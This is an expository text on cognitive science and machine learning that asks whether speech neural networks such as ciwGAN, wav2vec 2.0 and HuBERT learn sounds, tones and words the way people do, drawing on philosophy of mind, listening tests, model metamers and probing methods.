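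A test to distinguish the generators has to go beyond the nine recordings. Suppose each has to learn a new pronunciation of "back", with a vowel closer to that of "beck". The template generator replaces one recording, and "ask" stays as it was. If the assembler adjusts its stored vowel, "ask" changes too. The assembler might instead add a new vowel just for "back", so an unchanged "ask" would not prove that a generator uses templates. A change would be more informative. Researchers can run a similar test on people by altering how speakers hear their own voices through headphones. Speakers adjust their pronunciation to compensate, and an adjustment learned on one word may or may not carry over to another with the same vowel.

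Another test is to add words. For a new word made of familiar sounds, the assembler needs only a short recipe, whereas the template generator needs another recording. Twelve consonants and six vowels can form 12 × 6 × 12 = 864 sequences of consonant, vowel and consonant. To produce them all, the assembler needs 18 stored sounds and 864 recipes, while the template generator needs 864 recordings.

The template generator resembles, on a small scale, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour alone cannot make something intelligent. The machine's programmers write out every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It can converse sensibly about anything, but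 Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

One objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Block considers rough figures of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which give 10<sup>1500</sup> possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is challenging a definition of intelligence, and that a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. He adds that amending the definition to exclude such enormous searches concedes his point, because the amendment is a condition on internal processing.

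A lookup table is practical for nine words. A ciwGAN has enough first-layer weights for each code to hold something close to a separate template for each word, so researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it does. Šegedin and Beguš did so and found that similar vowels had similar weights in different words.

Block accepts that a being can be intelligent without processing information as humans do. He also imagines Martians who talk and behave like humans but whose minds work differently, and he considers it mere chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. By the same reasoning, a network might have real knowledge of how English sounds combine and still organise it differently from any English speaker.

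### Whether different mechanisms can do the same job

Philosophers call a mental state or capacity multiply realisable if physically different systems can have it. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) traces the idea to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all feel hunger or pain, though probably without sharing the same kind of brain state. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science except basic physics. In economics, for example, money can be coins, paper or digital codes, so no single physical description covers it, yet supply and demand apply to all three.

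If Putnam and Fodor are right, a network on a silicon chip could have the same phonemes as a speaker and combine them in the same steps. Their argument also makes such a match harder to establish. The more mechanisms can produce human-sounding speech, the harder it is to tell from the speech which one produced it.

Critics doubt that mechanisms that do the same job can differ so much. In one much-discussed case, surgeons redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex. The animals could still see, apparently with tissue that normally serves hearing. According to Polger, sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. The rewired ferrets may therefore not have had quite the same capacity as normal ones, and the mechanism behind it may not have been very different.

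Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues more generally that what a system does limits what it can be made of. Besides all-or-nothing electrical signals, the brain's chemistry, energy supply and non-neuronal cells all affect how it processes information. Speed matters too, because many mental processes have to keep pace with each other and with the outside world. A system that did everything a brain does might therefore have to be physically much like one. But Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about physically different systems sharing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, and cites some neural-network models as relatively successful examples.

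Saying nine isolated words is a narrow task that a table of recordings can do. Speakers also produce words they have never said before, correct themselves when they hear a mistake, and speed up when in a hurry. Each added requirement rules out some mechanisms. For example, the template generator fails on new words, and a WaveGAN cannot correct a word halfway through because it generates the whole sound at once. Cao's argument therefore gives researchers a reason to test networks on a wider range of tasks. But it doesn't show that only one mechanism would pass, and Marr held that there is usually a wide choice of algorithms for a given computation.

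Whether two mechanisms count as different also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Researchers have trained many small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. They disagreed about whether the networks all learn the same solution, because the internal circuits looked different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a more abstract procedure that these circuits share. A speech network and a brain might also differ in every circuit and still assemble words by the same abstract procedure.

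McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that psychologists can learn from the brain even if other physical systems could carry out the same mental processes. Some defenders of multiple realisability infer instead that psychologists can ignore the brain, much as a programmer can ignore the hardware. McGrath and Russin compare a cognitive scientist to someone working out the rules of chess by watching a game. The shape of a pawn is not essential, since people can play chess with coconuts, but if all the pieces in the front row look the same, that is a good clue that they move in the same way. Brain activity may likewise offer clues to how speakers group sounds, even if those groupings could exist in a machine. McGrath and Russin extend the point to neural networks, whose internal workings may suggest new hypotheses about people.

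A similar dispute concerns networks trained on text. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, respond to linguists who object that a match with human behaviour at Marr's computational level does not justify conclusions about the levels below. They agree that the physical differences between networks and brains are important, but point out that networks of different designs can arrive at similar internal representations. They regard these shared representations as good hypotheses about representations in the brain, but such hypotheses still need to be tested on people.

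### Competing theories of the speaker

Comparing a network with a speaker also requires an account of what happens inside the speaker, and phonologists do not agree on one. English aspiration illustrates the disagreement. In Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle's 1968 rule-based theory, a speaker stores the same plain /p/ for "pit" and "spit". A rule then adds aspiration when the /p/ begins a stressed syllable, as it does in "pit" but not in "spit".

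Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993, replaces such rules with ranked constraints. One constraint rules out a plain p at the start of a stressed syllable, and a lower-ranking one rules out aspirated consonants in general. The aspirated candidate wins for "pit" because it satisfies the higher constraint. That constraint does not apply to the p in "spit", so the lower one rules out the aspirated candidate and the plain p wins. The outcome is the same whether or not the stored form has aspiration.

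In exemplar theories, people remember many individual instances of words, including details of how they sounded. A speaker pronounces "pit" with aspiration because the remembered instances have it, and may need no separate rule. These theories easily explain why listeners recognise a word better when they hear it again in the same voice. Defenders of rules point out that English speakers also aspirate the p of an invented word such as "pim". Exemplar theorists reply that speakers can model new words on similar ones they remember.

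These theories predict different internal states even where the pronunciation is the same. In many Canadian accents, "writer" and "rider" have the same quick tap of the tongue but different vowels. On a rule-based account, one rule changes the vowel before t, and another then turns both t and d into a tap. The first rule produces an intermediate form of "writer" that has the new vowel but keeps its t, and speakers never pronounce this form. The basic version of Optimality Theory has no such form and cannot easily explain the difference in vowels, although its supporters have proposed several remedies. On an exemplar account, speakers remember how each word sounds. A network that developed the unpronounced form in one of its layers would resemble a speaker as described by the rule-based account, but not by the other two.

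Many linguists treat a grammar as a description of what speakers know, not as a sequence of events in the brain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic theory can be correct at the computational level even if the underlying mechanism is closer to a neural network that approximates it. If so, a speech network could agree with a rule-based theory of what speakers know without applying the aspiration rule as a separate step.

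Šegedin and Beguš found that the patterns for vowels in their network also carry traces of neighbouring sounds. They describe this as broadly consistent with exemplar theories, in which speakers store sounds in rich phonetic detail and in context. These theories usually also hold that people remember individual utterances. A ciwGAN has only one fixed set of first-layer weights for each word, so the resemblance is limited to contextual detail.

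## Whether human-like behaviour is evidence of a human-like process

Many researchers report that a neural network's responses match people's behaviour or brain activity, and conclude that the network works in a similar way. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this inference is a fallacy. Most of their examples are image-recognition networks, but anyone who hears a ciwGAN produce a convincing "suit" and concludes that it assembles words as speakers do is reasoning the same way.

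### Guest and Martin's argument

Guest and Martin reconstruct the usual inference as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

If every model that correlates with human data does what humans do, and a given model correlates with human data, then that model does what humans do. This argument is valid by modus ponens. But anyone who accepts its first premise must also accept, by modus tollens, that a model that does not do what humans do cannot correlate with human data.

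Researchers do not accept that conclusion. For example, changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Guest and Martin observe that researchers then say the network needs different training or a different design, and do not deny that it matched human data. They can't reasonably deny the match, because they measured it. The first premise should be given up instead, because this network agrees with people about ordinary photographs but still doesn't do what they do.

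Guest and Martin doubt that anyone would explicitly defend the first premise. The reverse premise, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data, is more plausible, but it makes the inference from correlation to human-like processing invalid. That inference affirms the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when a street-cleaning truck may have passed.

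They illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and show the same time. One contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so someone who assumed they worked the same way might try to wind the digital one. The assembler and the template generator likewise produce identical words by different means.

Under the reversed premise, any model that works as people do must match their data, so a model that fails to match the data does not work as people do. Comparing a model with human data can therefore provide evidence against a human-like process but cannot prove one. Guest and Martin do not object to using networks as models, and they regard a good fit to data as necessary but not sufficient.

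### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) extend the criticism to scientists who say they are reverse engineering the mind. They compare two historical cases of reverse engineering, in which people worked out how to make something others had already made.

Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain. They could judge each attempt by comparing properties such as its whiteness and translucency with the original's, and every further match made it more likely that they had made the same substance.

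In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360 computers. They wanted machines that would run the same programs and give the same output for every input, whether or not the hardware physically resembled IBM's. Some of the resulting machines had quite different internal designs, and one combined features that no single IBM model had.

Guest and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists are inconsistent. These scientists call the mind a computer, which implies that very different mechanisms could do the same job, but they then collect correlations between networks and brains as if comparing samples of a material such as porcelain. Such correlations can mislead, because two identical laptops may be running different programs, and a laptop and a single-board computer may be showing the same film.

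The porcelain case supports a stronger warning than Guest and colleagues draw from it, which is that even substances with matching properties can have different recipes. Bone china is white and translucent like porcelain, but it contains the ash of cattle bones.

The computer case is less conclusive, because running the same programs with the same results is only weak equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense. Someone who regards the mind as a computer can also look for a shared algorithm, and so has a reason to compare internal states. A correlation coefficient does not determine which internal similarities would indicate a shared algorithm, so researchers who make this comparison still have to specify them.

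### Inference to the best explanation

Scientists usually support a theory by arguing that it explains the data better than the alternatives do, rather than by deducing it from the data. A doctor who infers measles from a typical rash reasons the same way. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Guest and Martin acknowledge that it has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, so the form alone is not enough to discredit an argument from human-like behaviour. They still object that abduction requires good explanations to choose from, which the study of brains and networks may not yet have.

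Probability theory shows how much a match is worth. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a network works as people do in some stated respect, and $E$ the result that it passes a test. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% probability to $H$, the hypothesis that a network works as people do, and a network that does is certain to pass a test. If a network that works differently would pass 80% of the time, passing raises the probability of $H$ only to about 24%. If such a network would pass just 5% of the time, passing raises it to about 83%. The second test is risky, in the sense that a network with a different mechanism would probably fail it.

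The template generator produces the nine familiar words perfectly, so a model's success on the same test is weak evidence of a human-like process. Several tests can together provide strong evidence, but only if a different mechanism would not pass them all for the same reason, so even a hundred listening tests on the same nine words would add little to the first.

Guest and Martin's remaining objection also applies here, because researchers need some idea of what the different mechanisms are before they can estimate how often one would pass. They add that a cautious "may" in the conclusion makes an argument probabilistic without making its premises true.

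In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) defend researchers who don't abandon networks when they fail. They draw on the physicist Pierre Duhem's point, made in 1906, that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone can't establish which. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet rather than give up Newton's laws. On this view, the panda error shows that the network lacks whatever makes human vision more robust, which is useful to know when building the next one.

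Doerig and colleagues adopt the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members do not test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they test and revise. The programme deserves support as long as it keeps producing new predictions, some of which experiments confirm. The core assumption of Doerig and colleagues' programme is that researchers can best understand the brain's computations by modelling them in artificial neural networks.

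This defence protects the programme, but not claims about particular networks. The core could survive the failure of every network built so far, but a claim that a certain ciwGAN works like a speaker belongs to the belt, where Doerig and colleagues expect experiments to refute hypotheses. They also accept that very different systems can behave alike, so a network must match people on several levels, including errors, brain activity and development, before anyone can conclude that it performs a task in a human-like way. On development, they cite a finding that the performance of networks trained on images helped to predict the order in which children learn words, beyond the effect of word frequency.

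Guest and Martin's criticism therefore holds against any argument from a single good fit between model and human behaviour, but it is much weaker against a series of risky tests that each rule out a particular alternative.

### Whether hard tasks leave room for different mechanisms

Another way to defend the inference is to argue that there are few alternatives to exclude. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) asks whether neural networks can explain a mechanism. An older criterion seemed to require a model's parts to correspond fairly directly to the mechanism's parts. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Cao and Yamins allow for abstraction, so a model's internal structure need not be identical to its target's. They call such models "runnable abstractions", and *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* lists this description among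 several ways of defending networks as incomplete but genuine explanations.

Cao and Yamins also proposed the contravariance principle, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to perform it, and the more alike any two successful networks will be. Clocks can work in very different ways, perhaps because telling the time is an easy task.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove versions of this principle for two networks, A and B, that perform the same task. They distinguish two kinds of match at a given layer. In weak alignment, one fixed matrix $T$ and one fixed shift $a$ convert A's activity into B's for every input $x$:

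$$z^B(x) = T z^A(x) + a$$

In strong alignment, each unit in A has a counterpart in B with the same activity, apart from a possible scaling factor.

Their first theorem concerns networks that align weakly at two successive layers. Between these layers, each network applies a nonlinear function to every unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. This bends the network's response where each unit crosses zero. If the bends in A and B were in different places, no matrix and shift could convert one network's activity into the other's at the next layer. Every unit whose bend affects the task must therefore have a counterpart in the other network. If the task requires at least $m$ of a layer's $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the layer's units align strongly. For example, if a task requires 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 90% have counterparts.

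The second theorem assumes only that the two networks match at the final layer compared. If both networks are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates the work of others, the match extends backwards through the earlier layers, except for rare combinations of weights. Another version of the theorem allows for small errors in the final match.

If people and speech networks met these conditions, similar outputs would be strong evidence of similar internal states. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains are minimal in this sense and whether learning avoids the exceptional weights. The proofs are also about layered artificial networks, so applying them to a brain assumes that the brain is enough like one.

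The theorems are a poor fit for a ciwGAN trained on nine words, because a lookup table can perform its task. They are more relevant to networks that handle a large vocabulary, many voices and background noise, where a lookup table would fail.

### A network trained on Mandarin tones

Some researchers have compared what a ciwGAN learns with what children learn. Mandarin Chinese has four main tones, or pitch patterns, that distinguish words. The syllable "ba" means "eight" with a high, level tone and "father" with a falling one. The other two are a rising tone and a low tone that often dips. *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN* (Schenck and Beguš, 2025) tests whether a ciwGAN can learn these tones from unlabelled recordings.

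One study used recordings of six speakers pronouncing 410 syllables in each of four tones, and trained one network on the men's voices, one on the women's and one on both. Each network had four codes to match the number of tones, but the codes could instead have come to represent consonants or individual speakers.

Schenck and Beguš then generated 9,840 sounds from each network, combining the same 2,460 sets of random variables with each of the four codes. They measured pitch at 50 points in each sound and calculated how much of the variance in pitch the code explained, given the position in the sound. For comparison, they calculated how much of the variance in pitch in the original recordings the actual tone explained.

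| Sounds | Share of pitch variance explained |
|---|---|
| Real speech, men and women | 26.7% |
| Network trained on men | 12% |
| Network trained on men and women | 2.1% |
| Network trained on women | 1.8% |

The network trained on men's speech learned four fairly distinct patterns: a high tone that rises slightly, a rising tone, a falling tone and a low-falling tone. In the other two networks, the codes had only a slight effect on pitch. The differences between codes were statistically significant in all three networks, but with up to 492,000 pitch measurements per network, even tiny differences reach significance.

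The figure for real speech is not an ideal benchmark for the men's network because it includes both sexes, and the difference in pitch between men and women probably adds to the unexplained variance. The figure for real men's voices alone would probably be higher than 26.7%, which would put the network further from real speech than it appears in the table. Schenck and Beguš do not know why the network trained on women did worst, even though the women's wider pitch range should have made the tones easier to learn.

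Schenck and Beguš conclude that the network trained on speech from both sexes models a stage of human acquisition. It partly distinguished a high tone and a falling tone, but not the other two Mandarin tones. Children learning Mandarin also master the high and falling tones first, then the rising tone, and the low tone last.

This is weak evidence that the network learns as children do. A network that learned two of the four tones at random would have a one in six chance of learning these two. That would be modest support even for a prediction made in advance, and Schenck and Beguš appear to have noticed the parallel only after seeing the results. If the network had learned a different pair, they might have found another parallel, for example with the tones that adults confuse or those that are rare across languages.

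The comparison also treats a fully trained network as if it were a child partway through learning. Children who have mastered two tones go on to learn the rest, but this network had already completed 500 passes through its training data. The other two networks do not show the same pattern, since one learned all four tones and the other learned none consistently.

The network and children may also learn the tones in a similar order for different reasons. Most explanations for why falling tones are more common than rising ones across languages concern articulation, and a ciwGAN has no articulators. Schenck and Beguš think the network learned the falling tone because it is acoustically distinct, while the rising and low tones are so similar that native listeners confuse them. The same acoustic difference might help children. If so, the shared order may come from the sounds of Mandarin, like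 the spelling rule in Pylyshyn's box, and reveal little about the learner. A stricter test would be to predict the order in advance, train many networks, and save copies during training to see which tones each one learns first.

Schenck and Beguš also looked for pitch inside the men's network. They averaged each convolutional layer's activity across its channels, treated the result as a sound wave, and compared its pitch with that of the finished sound. The correlation was about 0 for the second layer, 0.078 for the third and 0.26 for the fourth, which is the last before the output. The fourth layer of an earlier network trained on English had a correlation of 0.53. They conclude that the third and fourth layers encode tone and that the earlier layers do not meaningfully represent pitch.

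The early layers may carry information about tone despite the low values. The code enters the network at the first layer, so any effect it has on pitch must pass through every later layer. In a generator of the usual size, the second convolutional layer has only 256 time steps for about a second of sound. A wave with so few steps cannot represent more than about 125 vibrations per second, and men's voices are often higher than that. At this layer, the method would therefore miss much of the pitch range even if the network had already determined the tone, perhaps in a form that does not resemble a sound wave.

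### Giving networks the same listening tests as people

Psychologists have designed many experiments to reveal how people process speech, and researchers can repeat some of them on networks. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) repeats one on how neighbouring Mandarin tones affect each other. After a syllable that ends high, a low tone starts higher than usual and resembles a falling one. Listeners allow for this, so they may hear the same sound as a low or a falling tone depending on the syllable before it.

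In the human experiment, people heard syllables from a 14-step series between a falling and a low tone, and chose which of the two tones they had heard. They chose the low tone more often after a syllable that ended high, and the falling tone more often after one that ended low. When they heard the syllable alone, their answers were in between.

Kirby and colleagues prepared about 192,000 similar sounds from recordings of 40 speakers. They tested two versions of wav2vec 2.0, one trained only on 1,000 hours of untranscribed Mandarin, and another fine-tuned on 178 hours of transcribed speech to recognise words. Since neither network can choose between two answers as a listener does, the researchers had to infer an answer from its internal activity. Their first method compared the activity for each sound $X$ with the activity for the two ends of its series:

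$$\text{sim}(X,\text{falling}) = 1 - \frac{D(X,\text{falling})}{D(X,\text{falling}) + D(X,\text{low})}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two patterns of activity. A value of 0.5 means the sound is equally close to both ends, and a higher value means it is closer to the falling tone. The second method used probes trained on natural syllables to distinguish the two tones.

Measured by the first method, the self-supervised network showed no compensation at any layer. The fine-tuned network showed small shifts in its later layers, but these did not match the human pattern. A preceding rising tone, which ends high, and a preceding falling tone, which ends low, have opposite effects in people but had much the same effect in the network.

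The probes showed some compensation in both networks, and their results were closest to the human results at the eighth layer of the fine-tuned one. With isolated syllables, people switch from one answer to the other along the series, but the probes did not reproduce this switch at any layer. For the fine-tuned network, their output was mostly "falling" whatever the pitch.

Kirby and colleagues conclude that learning to predict hidden stretches of speech is probably not enough to produce human-like compensation for tones. This negative result is useful, but Duhem's point applies to it. The probes were trained on syllables that the network processed within whole utterances, which may partly explain why they failed on isolated syllables. The first method avoids that problem, but assumes that sounds with the same tone produce similar average activity. The result may also be specific to tone,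 since an earlier study of English r and l found context effects in a purely self-supervised wav2vec 2.0.

*Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 networks with human listeners. The researchers used existing ratings of how similar two speakers of the same sex sounded, on a scale from −3 to +3. For each network, they averaged the activity in each layer over ten recordings of each speaker, calculated how similar these averages were for each pair of speakers, and correlated the results with the human ratings.

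Agreement with human listeners was partial and varied widely. WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, agreed well with listeners at most layers, while the text-to-speech system Qwen3-TTS agreed less. The parts of networks that generate output (decoders) generally agreed less with listeners than the parts that take in sound (encoders). The text-to-speech systems may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers gave them a recording without the text they normally also receive.

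How closely a network agrees with people about voices depends partly on what it was trained to do. In many networks, agreement declined in the deeper layers. The decline was greater in networks fine-tuned to recognise speech, probably because a recogniser has to identify the same word in any voice. In a network fine-tuned to represent speakers, agreement stayed fairly constant across layers.

Moderate agreement with these ratings is fairly weak evidence of a human-like process, because any network that registers pitch and vocal timbre would probably match the ratings to some extent, however it combined the two.

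### Sounds that networks recognise and people do not

These experiments use sounds that researchers chose because they already knew how people respond to them. Another method searches for sounds that the network treats as equivalent, whether or not anyone would have thought to test them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these sounds model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The term comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour.

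To make a metamer of a spoken word, the researchers record the network's activity at one stage while it processes a natural recording $x$. They then feed the network white noise and adjust the noise little by little, leaving the network's weights unchanged, until it produces nearly the same activity at that stage. In effect, they search for a sound $x'$ that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert f_\ell(x') - f_\ell(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_\ell(x) \rVert}$$

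where $f_\ell$ is the activity at stage $\ell$. Later stages receive information only from earlier ones, so once the activity matches at one stage, it also matches at every stage after it. The network therefore identifies the same word in both sounds. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if this was so and the match was far closer than between two random recordings.

The test used two networks trained to recognise words, both of which began with a fixed simulation of the cochlea. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and identified the word in the middle of each from a list of 793. The listeners' accuracy fell sharply for metamers from the networks' later stages, and most of these metamers sounded like noise. The networks still recognised them as the original words.

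This test is informative because of Guest and Martin's reversed premise. If a network disregards the same differences between sounds as people do when they recognise words, people should be able to recognise every metamer. If they cannot, the network differs from people, and the stage at which recognition fails helps to locate the difference. Metamers need not sound exactly like the originals, because people can hear differences that do not affect a word's identity, such as a change of voice, and a network trained only to identify words need not preserve them.

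Four self-supervised image networks failed a visual version of the test, so training on labelled examples is not the only cause of the mismatch. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to mislead it, made metamers easier to recognise. For the speech networks, it worked best when the changes were made to the simulated cochlea's output instead of the waveform. Even then, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural speech.

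When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended to fail too. Feather and colleagues infer that each network disregards some differences because of its own peculiarities, not because the task requires it. Training on the same demanding task had therefore not made these networks alike in the way that the contravariance principle might suggest. This does not contradict the theorems, since the networks were probably not minimal, but it makes the theorems harder to apply to networks in use. The speech networks were also among the best available predictors of brain responses to sound, so a network can predict brain responses well and still fail the metamer test.

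Much of the later work concerns images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers from single networks remain unrecognisable. But when the search switches between several networks every few steps, so that the image must be a metamer for all of them, the results can look natural and recognisable. The features that several networks share may therefore be closer to human perception than the features learned by any one of them.

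A search for metamers that starts from noise may give an unrepresentative picture of what a network treats as equivalent. The method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) finds images that differ more from the original than metamers do, yet for the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognise these images much more often than they recognise metamers. A search from noise can still reveal a mismatch, because a single metamer that people cannot recognise is enough. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends metamers to networks that process graphs, and *MAME* uses people's responses to guide the search.

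A ciwGAN's generator receives no sound, so researchers cannot make metamers for it in this way, but they could make them for the ciwGAN's Q-network. If people could not recognise "suit" in a metamer of a generated "suit", the Q-network would be identifying the word by cues that human listeners do not rely on. The generator learns to make sounds from which the Q-network can recover its codes, so the generated "suit" might contain such cues alongside the hiss, vowel and t that people hear.

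## Information a network contains and information it uses

Listening tests and metamers compare a network's responses to sound with people's, but researchers can also record every value inside the network. To interpret those values, they usually train a probe to predict a property of the sound, such as the current phoneme, from the activity of one layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a prominent method for analysing language networks and reviews its weaknesses. If a probe succeeds, the information was available to the probe, but the network may not use it.

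### How a probe works

In the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, each transformer layer has 768 values for every 20 ms of speech. To probe a layer, a researcher runs recordings through the network and labels each 20 ms frame with the phoneme the speaker was producing. A linear probe then gives each phoneme $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the frame's activity $h$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

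$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constants $b$, not the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two values per frame, and that one frame's values are (1.5, 0.5). If the weights are (2, 0) for s, (0, 2) for u and (1, 1) for t, and the constants are zero, the scores are 3, 1 and 2. The probabilities are 67% for s, 9% for u and 24% for t, so the probe's output is s. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on frames that were not used in training.

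A probe's high score is easy to misread without a baseline. Always guessing the most common phoneme gives some correct answers, and a probe on an untrained network can do better than that, because the network's random weights preserve much of the information in the sound. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, probed three speech networks before and after training. In the one that learned to match pictures with spoken captions, a probe on single frames identified phonemes only slightly better after training than before.

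A recording contains everything a listener needs to identify its words, and a network cannot add information about them that the recording lacks. The network's layers differ in how easily a simple classifier can read that information. Marr gave the example of numbers, where a power of ten is easier to recognise in decimal than in binary. In HuBERT, a linear probe identifies 46% of phonemes correctly from the last convolutional layer and 87% from the last transformer layer. Accuracy rises partly because the transformer combines neighbouring frames and partly because the information changes form.

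### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A powerful enough classifier could learn to recognise phonemes from the raw waveform, so its success on a network's internal states would reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk, using a network trained on text. The real task was to identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred. Since these tags follow no linguistic rule, a classifier can only memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

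| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was hardly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the network's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps with both tasks.

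That explanation reveals a weakness in the control. If a layer identifies each word, a probe can use that information to look up the word's random tag, so its success on the control task is only partly due to the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and looked unselective by this measure, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the correct labels to someone who has the network's activity. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule makes the message longer, even if its final accuracy is high.

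### Reading a word through its phonemes

Even a very simple probe can mislead when two properties are correlated. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may be identifying words and predicting their categories only as a result.

Speech networks raise the same problem with words and phonemes. If a probe can read /k/, /æ/ and /t/ from a layer, the layer contains enough information to identify "cat", whether or not the network treats "cat" as a unit. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested this on the smaller versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They labelled each frame of English audiobook recordings with its phoneme and word, and trained a linear probe to choose among 8,217 words.

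They then removed the phoneme information and trained the probe again. A regression estimated the typical activity $\hat{h}(p)$ for each phoneme $p$, and they subtracted it from every frame of that phoneme:

$$r = h - \hat{h}(p)$$

Suppose one of a layer's values averages 0.8 over all frames of /æ/, but is 1.1 in a frame from "cat" and 0.6 in a frame from "back". Subtracting the average leaves 0.3 and −0.2. This removes what the two frames shared as instances of /æ/ and keeps the difference between them.

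To check the subtraction, Huo and Dunbar trained another probe to identify phonemes before and after it:

| Layer | HuBERT, before | HuBERT, after | wav2vec 2.0, before | wav2vec 2.0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 46% | 78% | 51% | 35% |
| Transformer 3 | 75% | 29% | 78% | 28% |
| Transformer 6 | 84% | 29% | 84% | 26% |
| Transformer 9 | 86% | 28% | 85% | 28% |
| Transformer 12 | 87% | 36% | 74% | 51% |

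In the middle layers, accuracy fell from about 85% to under 30%. Some phoneme information survived, since always guessing the most common phoneme would give only 11.6% accuracy. In HuBERT's convolutional layer, the subtraction made phonemes easier to identify. This can happen because the amount subtracted depends on the correct phoneme. For example, if one of the layer's values is the same in most frames, subtracting a different average for each phoneme makes that value differ by phoneme.

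Word accuracy fell far less. After the subtraction, it still peaked at just over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. The two probes were probably relying on different information, because phoneme accuracy was about equally low throughout the middle layers, while word accuracy was much higher in some of them than in others.

The difference between "cat" and "back" in the example might only reflect the neighbouring sounds, which affect how a speaker pronounces the vowel. Huo and Dunbar therefore repeated the subtraction with sequences of two and three phonemes. They excluded sequences that contained a whole word from the regression to avoid subtracting the word itself. Removing three-phoneme sequences greatly reduced word accuracy in most layers. In the four best layers, accuracy for words of three to six phonemes dropped substantially but stayed well above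 the 50.3% expected from choosing the most common word for each three-phoneme sequence. So even if the subtraction had left all the information about these sequences in place, that information alone would not explain the result.

In these layers, each short frame therefore carries information about the whole word, beyond the sounds immediately around it. The training task did not require this. HuBERT learns to predict hidden stretches of speech of at least 200 ms, which contain about three phonemes on average, and its targets come from clustering individual frames.

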